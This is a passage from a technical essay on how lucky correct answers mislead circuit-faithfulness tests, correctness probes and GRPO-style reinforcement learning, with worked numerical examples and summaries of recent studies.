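If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit (every edge replaced) and 3 for the circuit being tested, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. A circuit scores above 1 if it favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model, and below 0 if it does worse than the empty circuit.

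The edge scores are also averages, and the procedure returns one circuit even if the examples rely on several mechanisms. To test whether measuring faithfulness would reveal the problem, Rai and colleagues mixed equal parts of two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then has to say what box D contains. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the 5% of edges with the highest scores.

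| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks don't work on each other's examples, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its edges, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore largely the two circuits combined, but its scores don't distinguish it from a single general mechanism.

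A mechanism can enter the circuit even if it accounts for fewer than half the examples. In GPT-2, Rai and colleagues mixed a sequence-copying task with indirect object identification, in which the model decides who receives something. When indirect object identification made up 30% of the examples, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on that task as a circuit found for it alone. If lucky predictions behave like a second task, a circuit that researchers interpret as knowledge could contain much of a shortcut when around 30% of correct predictions are lucky.

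Rai and colleagues found this effect of mixing in all ten task pairs they tested with their main discovery method, but in only seven of nine with a cruder one. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it had essentially captured only addition.

### Mixtures within one task

A model may handle examples of one task in different ways, which is a more realistic danger than researchers accidentally mixing addition with questions about boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the vocabulary. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit performed worse on the target variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

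Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one and 7 in neither. In one entity-binding test on Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way failure could also mean that one circuit includes most of what the other needs. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. All nine pairs of sequence-completion variants transferred in both directions.

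Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before averaging. Their method records which edges mattered for each example, compresses the record to 20 numbers and groups examples with similar records. It then finds a separate circuit for each group. The grouping uses no task labels, but it separated examples of different tasks perfectly in all three mixtures they tried.

The method was less reliable within a task. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, it put most examples of the two variants into different groups, but only four pairs gave circuits that clearly covered different variants. Random groups also showed a boundary in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers had to set the number of groups in these tests because the automatic choice produced too many.

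The method may fail to separate lucky answers from recall, because it often misses subtle differences, and recall and inference from a name can complete the same sentence. Even if the grouping were perfect, a researcher would still need evidence such as popularity or invented names to identify which group contained recall.

### Why agreement on correct answers is weak evidence

A circuit can reproduce a model's correct answers without working as the model does. In indirect object identification, a prompt might say that Sara and Courtney went to the hospital and that Courtney gave a bone to someone. The right answer is Sara. A circuit could reach it by avoiding the repeated name or by preferring the name that appears once, and the answer would not show which method it used.

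In the odds calculation from the first section, evidence helps only if it is more probable under one explanation than under the other. A circuit that captures the model's mechanism will agree with the model's correct answers, but so will almost any other circuit that can do the task. The likelihood ratio for each correct answer is therefore close to 1, and even thousands of them may add little. Errors are more informative because two different methods that can do the task are less likely to make the same mistakes.

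Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured agreement between circuit and model separately for the model's correct answers and its errors. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always named the right person would therefore agree with the model on more than 99% of prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

The circuits they tested came fairly close to this. One was a well-known circuit assembled by hand, and the others came from three automated methods. When the researchers replaced everything outside each circuit with average values, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The handmade circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.956 and reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

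Such a gap may have a less damaging explanation. Models tend to make errors when two answers have nearly equal scores, and a small disturbance can then change the choice. Correct answers usually have a wider margin, so the same disturbance is less likely to change them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each error with a correct answer that the model had chosen by a similar margin.

Comparing errors with correct answers that had similar margins removed some of the gaps in agreement. On a set of difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1's edges had matched 80.0% of correct answers and 54.9% of errors. Among correct answers with similar margins, agreement fell to 46.7%, lower than for the errors. In indirect object identification, a gap remained in all twelve combinations of circuit and replacement method, and the handmade circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct answers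 and 14.8% of the errors. Narrow margins explain much of the gap for some of the science questions but little of it for the handmade circuit.

Including more errors in the data helped only partly. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight during discovery. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Adding missing parts to the handmade circuit worked much better. The researchers searched for attention heads that the circuit had left out and restored 63, counting a head once for each position where it was restored. On new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model's errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%.

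Restoring the heads also revealed an influence that the original circuit lacked. The choice of name partly depended on the object in the sentence, which should not affect who receives it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack", the extended circuit switched to the correct name in 107 of 137 cases. The same influence may well be present when the model answers correctly, but a test based on successes cannot detect it because it leaves those answers unchanged.

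A circuit that reproduces a model's errors still may not share its mechanism. In some of the experiments, shifting the scores towards the repeated name reproduced as many errors as more elaborate changes to the replacement values. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of a good circuit.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

The argument for mixed mechanisms relies partly on finding different circuits for different examples. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that such differences can be misleading. They gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) a task that required copying a word from earlier in a random sequence. In each condition, the words came from one of four frequency bands, from relatively rare to very common, or from a mixture of them. They ran circuit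 discovery three times for each model and condition, producing 75 circuits.

The circuits looked more specialized than they were, a pattern that Bayat Makou and colleagues call phantom specialization. Circuits from the same band had more edges in common than circuits from different bands, and larger models had more edges that appeared in only one band's circuits. But adding the edges from one band to the core that all the circuits shared improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the original band. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

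Much of the variation came from the discovery process. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, although the circuits worked equally well on one another's test prompts. A model often has several routes that can do the same job, and small differences in the examples can determine which route the algorithm keeps.

This weakens the structural part of Rai and colleagues' evidence. They found a median edge overlap of 0.45 for circuit pairs that failed to transfer in either direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, two circuits for the same band overlapped by only 0.385 on average. The transfer failures are stronger evidence because they concern what the circuits can do. But Rai and colleagues set their threshold for failure by resampling the test prompts, which does not measure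 how much a circuit's performance would change if they repeated the discovery with new examples.

The test can also make a circuit look worse than it is. Researchers replace the signals outside a circuit, but the parts inside still receive some of those replacements as input. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the one with the better faithfulness score also agreed more often with the model's answers on new prompts. For a task about comparing years, they checked whether the answers were valid instead. Across four tasks and four discovery methods, the score favoured the circuit that did worse on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

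When the replacement values came from other real prompts, the worse circuit was only about one or two percentage points behind on average in these cases. The gap could be much larger with cruder replacements, such as setting signals to zero. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals around the circuits in 100 persistent cases, the score favoured the better circuit in 96 of them. A circuit may therefore fail to transfer because it is sensitive to the replacement values, not because the model uses another mechanism. Geng and colleagues' own standard also has limits, because a circuit can match the model's answers on new prompts without working in the same way.

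Bayat Makou and colleagues' result leaves open the possibility that some differences between circuits are real. Word frequency gives a model little reason to copy in different ways, and their tests could have missed very small effects or differences within a single component. As a control with two known mechanisms, they trained small models to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized list after another. Direct tests on six of these models confirmed that the two rules used different components, and circuit discovery then found circuits that differed in both their edges and their function.

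The choice between copying and memory is closer to the Lindgren problem than the choice between rare and common words is. A similar experiment on birthplaces would run circuit discovery separately on answers that a model had recalled and answers it had inferred from names. Repeating the discovery several times for each kind of answer, and testing each circuit on the other kind of prompt, would show whether circuits for different kinds of answer differ more than circuits for the same kind.

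## Probes trained on whether the answer was correct

A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states whether the model's answer is right. Its training labels are based on whether answers were correct, which circuit discovery uses to select examples. When such a probe works well, researchers often conclude that the model has some internal record of what it knows. Lucky answers weaken that conclusion because they get the same label as answers the model knew.

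### How researchers build a correctness probe

A researcher collects a model's answers to many questions, labels each answer right or wrong, and saves the model's hidden state at a chosen layer and position, such as the last token of the answer. The researcher then fits a classifier, usually logistic regression, that estimates from the hidden state the probability that the answer is right, and tests it on new questions.

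These probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built probes for models that reason at length. They split each response where the model changed course with a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check", had another model grade the intermediate answer in each piece, and trained a small network to predict that grade from the hidden state at the end of the piece. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on school arithmetic scored only 0.56 on the puzzles. Ending the reasoning once a probe was confident enough shortened responses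 by up to 24% without reducing accuracy.

Luck hardly matters when the probe is used to decide when to stop, since the answer only needs to be right, but it does matter when researchers use the probe's score as evidence that the model knows something.

### What a perfect detector of knowledge would score

In the first section's example, a model knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses blindly among four options on the other 60. It gets 55 right, 15 of them by luck, and 45 wrong. Suppose a perfect detector of knowledge outputs 1 when the model knows the answer and 0 when it does not.

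Now draw one correct and one wrong answer at random. With probability 40/55 the model knew the correct one, and the detector ranks it higher. With probability 15/55 the correct answer was lucky, so both answers score 0 and the tie counts as half:

AUROC = 40/55 + ½ × 15/55 = 0.86

The detector makes no mistakes about knowledge. It falls short of 1 because the labels require it to tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

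Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, give a general formula for labels that mix two groups in this way. Let π be the share of correct answers that the model knew, and π′ the share of wrong answers that it knew but got wrong anyway. Rewritten in terms of AUROC, the formula is

AUROC against correctness = ½ + (π − π′) × (AUROC against knowledge − ½)

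Here π is 40/55 and π′ is 0. A probe that scores 0.90 at detecting knowledge would score 0.79 against the correctness labels.

The formula assumes that, inside the model, lucky answers look like any other guess. Such luck lowers the score without changing which ranking is best, so an ideal predictor of correctness also detects knowledge as well as possible. Charoenphakdee and colleagues guarantee this only for a family of training objectives that excludes logistic regression, so an ordinary probe may do somewhat worse.

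In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested probes on answers that were almost certainly guesses. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus, and wrote multiple-choice questions about events after the models' release. They kept only the questions that models of three sizes all failed to answer correctly in 11 attempts each without options. Given options, the models got 33% to 44% right. A linear probe scored 71 to 83 out of 100 on facts from the training corpus but 51 to 64 on these later events. Low scores are to be expected if little inside the model separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one.

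### When the probe learns a shortcut

Shortcuts are more damaging than blind guesses because a probe can learn to recognize them. Suppose the model guesses all 15 lucky answers in the example from names. On the other 45 questions, it has no useful cue and is always wrong. The table compares two possible probes.

| Probe gives a high score when | AUROC against correctness | AUROC against knowledge |
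|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| The model knows the answer or has a useful name | 1.00 | 0.88 |

A researcher who picks the probe that scores higher on correctness labels will pick the one that treats guessing from names as knowledge. In this example, a score above 0.86 is a sign that the probe predicts which guesses will succeed.

Because real shortcuts sometimes fail, a probe with graded scores can place shortcut answers between recalled answers and blind guesses, as long as recall is more reliable than the shortcut. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the correct ranking is preserved under a broad range of input-dependent label errors. The ranking is not preserved if the shortcut succeeds more often than recall, which could happen if awkward prompts often make recall fail.

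Researchers can use the model's wrong answers to check whether shortcuts and recall look different inside it. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated such errors from those that had little to do with the subject in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject.

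For a Llama model, detectors separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on a stored association, regardless of whether the answer is true. A lucky correct answer from the same kind of association would presumably look like recall too, although they did not separate lucky answers from other correct ones.

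Their result also complicates PRISM's reliance on popularity as a sign of memorization. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

### Training on questions the model probably knows

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to remove some of this confusion from the training data. They wanted to know whether models store facts that they fail to express, and they distinguished four combinations of knowing and being correct:

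| | The model knows the answer to the question | The model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| This answer is correct | Known and correct | Unknown and correct |
| This answer is wrong | Known and wrong | Unknown and wrong |

The upper right cell contains the lucky answers. Ordinary training data has few answers from this cell or the lower left one, because models usually answer correctly when they have learned the relevant fact and wrongly when they have not. A probe can therefore do well by learning to detect which questions the model has learned the answers to. If the model has learned where Astrid Lindgren was born, such a probe might give "Sweden" and "Norway" the same high score as answers to that question, because its score depends on the question rather than the answer.

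Gekhman and colleagues instead used pairs of answers from the left column, an approach they call knowledge-aware probing. They selected questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, in which it always picks the most probable next token. For each question, they then sampled other answers until they found a wrong one. Both answers in a pair concern a question the model supposedly knows, so recognizing the question does not help a probe tell them apart. Gekhman and colleagues described the risks of ordinary training data as possibilities and did not test whether these affected their own setting.

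The method assumes that a correct greedy answer shows knowledge, but it can also be a lucky guess. Greedy answers were right on about 21% of the test questions. If the training questions were similar and the model guessed correctly on 1% of the questions where it lacked the knowledge, about 4% of its correct greedy answers would be lucky. If it guessed correctly on 5% of them, about 20% would be.

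The researchers kept the guessing rate down by asking only about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Spouses and authors are hard to guess, but product names can reveal manufacturers. One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The researchers removed questions that contained the reference answer, but this one stayed in because its reference answer was "Volvo Buses", and "Volvo" counted as correct. Saynova and colleagues' filter for overlap between an answer and its subject would catch cases like this.

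A lucky pair does limited damage if the guess was random, because no hidden state can predict its label. If the guess came from a shortcut, the pair trains the probe to score the shortcut's answer higher. In every pair, lucky or not, the correct answer is the model's top answer and the wrong one is usually less probable, so the probe could learn which answer the model assigns more probability to.

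The results suggest that the probe learned more than the model's preferences. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and measured how often the probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. Across three models, the probe did better than every score based on the model's output probabilities, by 40% on average. In 9% of questions, it ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had not produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, which a probe that had learned only the model's preferences could not do.

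These comparisons do not rule out that the probe detects well-formed answers rather than correct ones. The correct training answers all matched a database entry exactly, and the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely wordings more common.

### Signals that outsiders can read

A probe may also predict correctness from information that is available without the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example. If a test combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after a model's training, a probe can score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as its length, topic and year.

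In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or those of a different model given the same question. They call information public if any model can extract it from the question, and private if only the target's own states contain it.

On the full test sets, the other models' states generally predicted a model's correctness about as well as its own states did. The model could still have private information, because pairs of the three models succeeded or failed together on an average of about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A signal about whether one model knows the answer is therefore quite informative about the others. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There,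 a model's own states gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but had no advantage in mathematics. The probes read the state at the end of the question, so the mathematics result does not cover signals that arise during the reasoning.

The distinction helps with some kinds of luck. Any model can use Lindgren's Swedish name to guess her birthplace, so the ease of guessing it is mostly public. A private signal is better evidence of memory, although a false association that only one model has learned would also be private. Questions on which two models disagree also contain many lucky answers. If both guess independently among four options, exactly one will be right 37.5% of the time. Ashuach and colleagues found much lower probe scores on these questions. They attribute the lower scores to the models' uncertainty, and luck probably contributes.

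The text of an answer can predict whether it is correct as well as the hidden state can. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the text, including its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.82 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can easily see. Grading by overlapping keywords counted 15.7% of answers as correct, while careful grading counted 5.5%. Keyword labels also made the probes look better than they were, because the labels depended on how the answers were worded.

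Text features do not always predict correctness so well. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier using 202 text features reached an AUROC of only 0.585 when predicting whether a model's second answer to a trivia question was right. Problem difficulty needs a separate check, because *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports that a probe predicting whether models can still solve edited problems largely detects how hard the problems are.

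### What final-answer labels combine

The longer a model's reasoning, the more errors it can contain that a label for the final answer doesn't record. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes on final-answer labels for two Qwen3 models solving hard mathematics problems. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probes' advantage was statistically clear but below the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance.

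They then sorted the wrong responses by how long they remained recoverable. They had the model continue each response several times from various points and recorded the rollout rate, the share of continuations that reached the right answer. Some responses were to problems beyond the model from the start. Others were recoverable until one step made them unrecoverable, and the rest were near misses that remained recoverable throughout.

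For the larger model, the probe gave 81% of the ruined responses and 47% of the near misses at least an even chance of being correct. It ranked a ruined response above a near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, trained partly on rollout rates, did so only 40% of the time using the same hidden states. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so Subhnil and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to the labels alone.

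This study sorts incorrect responses, so it applies to lucky correct ones only by analogy. Correct responses also differ in ways that the final label doesn't record. One may have been likely to succeed from the start, while another contains an invalid step and reaches the right number by luck. If the ranking of failures depends on how researchers train the probe, the ranking of successes may too, and a high overall AUROC would not show whether it does.

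### Comparing two answers to the same question

The most convincing evidence for probes comes from comparing answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty and most other features of the question constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) sampled several answers to logic questions from a model that runs its layers repeatedly for each token. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from responses that had not yet stated an answer. It scored a response that ended up right above one that ended up wrong on the same question 74% of the time.

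That is well above chance, although it is based on only 73 pairs. Another language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the signal was visible in the text. The result was inconclusive on school mathematics and on a second version of the model. The logic questions had only three possible answers (true, false or unknown), so some of the right answers were probably lucky, which would have made the probe's task harder.

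Other probes are weaker at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models on factual questions. A probe's estimates matched actual accuracy with errors 5 to 38 times smaller than those of the models' stated confidence. But the probe mainly identified which questions the model knew. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for one model and 0.637 for the other, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer.

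Villuri and colleagues found a much stronger signal when they controlled the wording. They asked a small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the model answered yes every time. It was therefore right 600 times, but none of those answers depended on whether the conclusion was valid. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. On invalid conclusions that swapped the roles of two things while keeping the same words, its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.59 for a probe that had no access to the premises.

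The 600 correct answers were lucky, even though the model had information that could have produced them properly. Most of that information was also in the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no". Moving the threshold between the two raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. Villuri and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare probes with these output probabilities before concluding that a model has information that its outputs don't reveal.

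### Labels that use more than one answer

Several studies replace the single correct answer with a label that luck is less likely to satisfy.

| Label | Effect on blind guesses | What can still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Accepts them | Any kind of luck |
| Success over repeated samples | Rejects most, if the guesses vary | Shortcuts and guesses that stay the same |
| Success across paraphrases | Rejects most, if the rule is strict | Shortcuts that survive rewording |
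| Rollout rate | Lowers their score | Invalid reasoning that often reaches the answer |

*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labels a question as known if the model answers it correctly five times out of five and as unknown if it fails all five times. Five independent random guesses among four options have about a one in a thousand chance of all being correct. A language model's guesses are not independent, though, and a guess based on a shortcut can easily be correct all five times.

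Averages over repeated samples also contain chance variation. Xi and colleagues trained models to state a confidence level, using either the model's accuracy over 20 samples or the probe's score as the target. Sampled accuracy better estimated how often the model was right, but the models trained on the probe's score were better calibrated. The researchers attribute this to variation in sampled accuracy that the hidden state does not encode. Lucky guesses would be one source of that variation.

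The result of testing a model's knowledge with paraphrased questions depends heavily on how many it must answer correctly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) measures the share of rewordings that a model answers correctly and calls knowledge accessible if even one works. Among questions that the models answered correctly under only some wordings, the median share correct over 30 rewordings was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. A strict rule would count most of these questions as ones the model can't answer. The lenient rule can count lucky guesses as knowledge, because a model that guesses correctly 1% of the time has a 26% chance of at least one success in 30 independent tries.

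Rollout rates suit long reasoning because they can change from one step to the next. Probes can predict them fairly well. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.157 for a small Qwen3 model and 0.121 for a larger one. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25 for single outcomes. The rates are noisy when researchers sample only a few continuations. If one continuation in five succeeds from a given point, eight attempts will all fail 17% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues also note that a continuation counts as a success if its final answer is right, even if the argument is invalid. A model that reliably reaches the right answer by a faulty method therefore gets a high rollout rate.

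Researchers can test a trained probe on questions whose answers the model cannot have stored. If the probe gives a high score to "Sweden" as the birthplace of an invented person with a Swedish name, it has learned to recognize the shortcut, whichever of these labels they used to train it.

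## What a lucky answer does to a policy-gradient update

In reinforcement learning, a lucky answer changes the language model, because training makes the guess, shortcut or faulty argument behind it more likely to occur again. A lucky answer in a probe's training data can mislead the researcher who uses the probe, but it does not change the model.

### From a reward to an update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1, is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the model's weights directly to make well-rewarded responses more probable. One update has four steps:

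1. The model generates a group of rollouts for the same question, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward R, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm computes the mean reward μ of the group and its standard deviation σ, and gives each rollout the advantage A = (R − μ)/σ.
4. The algorithm changes the weights so that every token of a rollout becomes more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. The larger A is, the stronger the push.

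When rewards are only 0 or 1, σ equals √(μ(1 − μ)), so a correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − μ)/μ) and a wrong one has an advantage of −√(μ/(1 − μ)). The table gives the values for a group of eight rollouts.

| Correct rollouts in the group | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
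| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single lucky success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of this size. If that rollout is 2,000 tokens long and the invalid step takes up 50 of them, all 2,000 get +2.65. The seven failures get −0.38 on every token, even if the reasoning in one of them was correct until an error in the last addition.

Lone successes are typical of hard questions, where luck accounts for the largest share of correct answers. In the earlier example, a model solves a question properly 1% of the time and gets the right answer by luck another 1% of the time. About 85% of its groups of eight contain no correct answer, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The other 15% usually contain exactly one correct answer, and half of those answers are lucky. Roughly half of the updates from this question therefore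 push the model towards a flawed response at full strength.

### Why sound reasoning gains on average

Over many updates, the failures of flawed reasoning can outweigh its lucky successes. Wen and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect in the published version of their paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The proof uses the same p, α and β as the formula for the lucky share, with p now the share of rollouts whose written reasoning is sound. The mean reward is

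μ = pα + (1 − p)β

A sound rollout earns α on average and a flawed one earns β. Subtracting μ from each and dividing by σ gives

average advantage of sound rollouts = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

average advantage of flawed rollouts = −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first expression is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues assume a large group, but the signs also hold in small groups, because correct rollouts never have a negative advantage, wrong ones never have a positive one, the advantages in a group sum to zero, and sound rollouts are correct more often.

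Suppose 30% of rollouts use sound reasoning (p = 0.3), and that sound rollouts reach the correct answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and flawed ones 25% of the time (β = 0.25). The mean reward μ is then 0.445 and the standard deviation σ is 0.497. Sound rollouts have an average advantage of +0.92 and flawed ones −0.39, so training should favour sound reasoning. Yet 0.175/0.445, or 39%, of the rewarded rollouts are flawed, and each of these gets an advantage of +1.12, the same as a correct rollout with sound reasoning. Training discourages flawed reasoning only because it fails three times out of four, and each failure gets −0.90.

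The theorem therefore applies only if flawed reasoning produces wrong answers often enough. Wen and colleagues think it usually will, because a model has already learned much knowledge and logic before reinforcement learning starts. But they warn that the condition may fail when a bias or false belief happens to lead to the right answer. They suspect this explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first learning from worked examples, wrote hard-to-read responses that mixed languages. This explanation doesn't fit the theorem very well, since an argument that switches between English and Chinese can still be valid.

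### When memorised answers outgrow sound reasoning

β is an average over kinds of flawed reasoning that may succeed at very different rates. In the example, suppose a seventh of the flawed rollouts state an answer the model has memorised, with an argument that does not support it, and the rest are guesses.

| Kind of rollout | Share of rollouts | Correct | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 30% | 90% | +0.92 |
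| Memorised answer | 10% | 95% | +1.02 |
| Guess | 60% | 13% | −0.63 |

The memorised answers and the guesses together are still right 25% of the time, so the theorem still applies and flawed rollouts still have an average advantage of −0.39. But the memorised answers alone now have a higher average advantage than sound reasoning.

Training also changes β. The next table shows the example over many updates, assuming that each kind of rollout becomes more or less common in line with its average advantage and that its success rate stays fixed.

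| Point in training | Sound | Memorised | Guesses | Accuracy | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% | 44.5% | 0.25 |
| Sound reasoning peaks | 68% | 30% | 2% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Memorised answers draw level | 50% | 50% | 0% | 92.5% | 0.95 |
| Much later | 13% | 87% | 0% | 94% | 0.95 |

The guesses disappear first, which leaves mostly memorised answers among the flawed rollouts. The success rate of flawed rollouts, β, therefore rises until it exceeds α, the rate for sound reasoning. By the same formulas, the update then favours flawed reasoning over sound reasoning. Accuracy rises throughout, so the reward alone would not reveal the problem. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, as the model sheds biases and false beliefs. That seems right for guesses and for errors that often lead to wrong answers, but not for flawed methods that nearly always work.

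The example overstates the danger in one respect because it covers only one question. A memorised answer helps only with that question, while a sound method also helps with many others, and updates from all of these questions strengthen the method. Training would probably also raise α above 0.9. Memorised answers should do best when a model is trained repeatedly on a small set of questions.

The theorem's guarantee is fairly narrow. While α exceeds β on a question, sound rollouts have a positive average advantage and flawed ones a negative one. Some kinds of flawed reasoning can still spread, and α may not stay above β. Flawed reasoning may also survive indefinitely, because once all the rollouts in a group are correct, every advantage is zero. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the flawed share of correct answers stayed near 30% on questions the model had fully learned. They acknowledge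 that the theorem covers only the questions used in training.

### Spurious programs and the value of a head start

Researchers in semantic parsing, the task of translating ordinary language into programs, encountered this problem before language models could reason at length. Suppose a system learns only from the correct answer to the question "Which city has the most people?" and has a table of cities to work with. The right program finds the row with the largest population. Researchers call a program spurious if it reaches the correct answer by the wrong method, such as returning the first row when the largest city happens to be listed first.

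In 2017, Kelvin Guu and colleagues compared how reinforcement learning and maximum marginal likelihood weight the programs that produce the right answer. Reinforcement learning weights each program by its current probability. Maximum marginal likelihood divides those weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 for every question. If the right program has a probability of 1% and a spurious one, which reaches the answer by luck, has 9%, reinforcement learning gives them weights of 0.01 and 0.09, while maximum marginal likelihood gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

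| Method | Weight of right program | Weight of spurious program |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Maximum marginal likelihood | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under both common methods, the spurious program gets nine times the weight of the right one, although both produce the same answer. In GRPO, the same imbalance comes from sampling. Every correct rollout in a group has the same advantage, but the model generates spurious ones nine times as often, so they are reinforced nine times as often. A program that is slightly more probable at the start by accident can end up far more probable.

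Guu and colleagues made the weights more even, with equal weights as the extreme case, and added randomness to the search so that the system would find less probable programs. They reported significant gains over earlier systems on a task of following a series of instructions. But equal weights only stop an early lead in probability from deciding which program the system learns. If ten spurious programs give the right answer for every sound one, sound programs still get one eleventh of the weight.

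The effect of a head start also exposes a gap in the theorem's last step. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound rollouts must rise because their average advantage is positive. This holds if each response's probability grows in line with its advantage, as in the table of training stages above. An ordinary gradient update also depends on how often the model already gives each response. Imagine a model that keeps a separate adjustable score for every possible response:

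- It gives one sound response 10% of the time, and its answer is right 60% of the time.
- It gives one memorised response 30% of the time, and its answer is always right.
- It spreads the other 60% over 1,000 different guesses, which are always wrong.

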